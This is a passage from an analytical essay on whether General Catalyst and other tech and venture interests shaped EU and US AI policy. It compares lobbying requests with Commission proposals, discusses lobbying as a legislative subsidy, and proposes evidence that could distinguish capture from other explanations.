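In January 2026 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back*, which compares the European Commission's omnibus proposals on AI and data protection with the requests of large technology companies and their trade associations. It also reports that the digital industry's annual spending on lobbying rose by about 34 percent, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. The only known figure for General Catalyst's lobbying in Europe is about €175,000 for Germany in 2025, roughly a thousandth of the industry's total that year, though it excludes whatever the firm spent in Brussels.

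Some proposals closely match what lobby groups requested. Under the AI Act, a company that uses AI for a listed purpose can decide that its system is not high-risk, but must register that decision publicly. The Commission proposed deleting the registration duty, after Dot Europe, a trade association whose members include large technology companies, had asked for almost exactly that change.

In other cases, the match is much looser. Google wanted to let companies refuse a person's request for their own data if answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed to let companies refuse when the person was abusing the right of access. Both changes would weaken that right, but on different grounds.

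A proposal can also closely match a lobbying request because both have a common source. DigitalEurope, another trade association, asked the EU to clarify that data with the names removed is not personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, and the Commission proposed something very similar. But in September 2025, two months before the proposal, the EU's highest court had ruled that such data is not always personal data for every recipient, so the Commission could have taken the idea from that ruling.

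The comparison does not name General Catalyst or any other venture firm. This is very weak evidence that venture firms had no influence, because the campaigners were comparing the proposals with the requests of large technology companies and would not have noticed a match with anyone else's. They did, however, credit the insurance industry with the decisive lobbying on automated decisions, so they were willing to look beyond technology companies when the evidence supported it.

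General Catalyst's role in the AI Act delay looks smaller when its coalition's request is compared with those of trade associations. DigitalEurope wanted the high-risk duties to begin at least 12 months after the technical standards were published, and CCIA made a similar request. General Catalyst's coalition had simply asked for a two-year delay. The Commission's original proposal tied the start date to the standards, so its design was closer to what the trade associations had requested.

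Matching text can prove that an idea was available to officials before they acted. To show that they took it from a particular group, a researcher would want an unusual phrase or number that appears nowhere else, or a document in which an official names the source.

### Lobbying as help for allies

Not all influence involves changing minds. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff tried to explain why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if the aim were to persuade or buy votes. They argue that legislators have many goals and not enough time or staff, so lobbyists give their allies research, political intelligence and labour to help them do more of what they already wanted to do.

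This describes much of the General Catalyst Institute's work well. Suppose a congressional aide who wants to speed up military purchasing has 100 hours for the project and would need 60 of them to research reforms. If the institute gives her a report with ten recommendations, she can spend those 60 hours drafting a bill and finding supporters instead. Her opinion is the same as before, but her bill is more likely to pass.

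The theory also fits other evidence. Bertrand and colleagues' more innocent explanation applies essentially the same idea to nonprofits. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that industry can support people whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs", rather than pay them to change their views.

This kind of help is less troubling than bribery, but it isn't harmless. The aide's colleague may care just as much about protecting tenants from faulty screening software, but nobody gives him a finished report. Over time, Congress will do more on subjects where somebody can profit from helping. If the results are bad for the public, this would still count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, even if every official acted sincerely. Subsidy is therefore an alternative to the idea that lobbyists corrupt officials, but it can still lead to capture.

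### Do venture firms balance larger companies?

Venture investors also answer the charge of capture by saying that large companies already dominate policymaking and that they themselves give startups a voice. There is some truth in this. Bertrand and colleagues note that larger companies are more likely to have a charitable foundation. Small companies therefore have less opportunity to use gifts in the way that *Hall of Mirrors* describes. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees also thought that large companies have more control over what trade associations say.

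Startups and their investors can offset the largest companies' influence only when the two groups want different things. On preemption, the biggest request of 2025, they mostly wanted the same thing. According to Carvão and colleagues, Google, Meta and OpenAI asked for it, as did True Ventures and the General Catalyst Institute. When startups and their investors join a campaign that the largest companies already support, they make it look broader but don't counter those companies' influence. Wei and colleagues are also suspicious of companies that accuse others of regulatory capture when the accusation suits their own interests, and they cite Andreessen Horowitz as one of several examples.

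The claim is more plausible in defence. There the institute wants the Pentagon to buy from new manufacturers, and the established contractors would lose business if it did.

### What evidence would settle it?

The three accounts make different predictions, so better records could help to choose between them.

| Account | What one would expect to find | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Officials change position after hearing from investors, against their own experts' advice, and the public loses | No documented case for General Catalyst |
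| Subsidy | Officials held the position already, and do more about it once they get help | Fits the Gulf report and much of the defence work |
| Balance | Investors and large companies want opposite things, and officials move towards the investors | Weak on preemption, more plausible in defence |

A useful test of the institute's advice would be whether it changes when the firm's holdings do. If General Catalyst sold its stake in a large AI developer and the institute soon began to support stricter duties for developers, the portfolio was probably driving the advice. If the institute kept the same position through several such sales, its claim to believe in what it recommends would be more credible.

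The most useful evidence on the EU delay would be the Commission's internal documents from July to November 2025, between the "Stop the Clock" letter and the proposal. They might show which options officials considered, when they decided on a delay, and whether anyone mentioned the letter or the study behind it.
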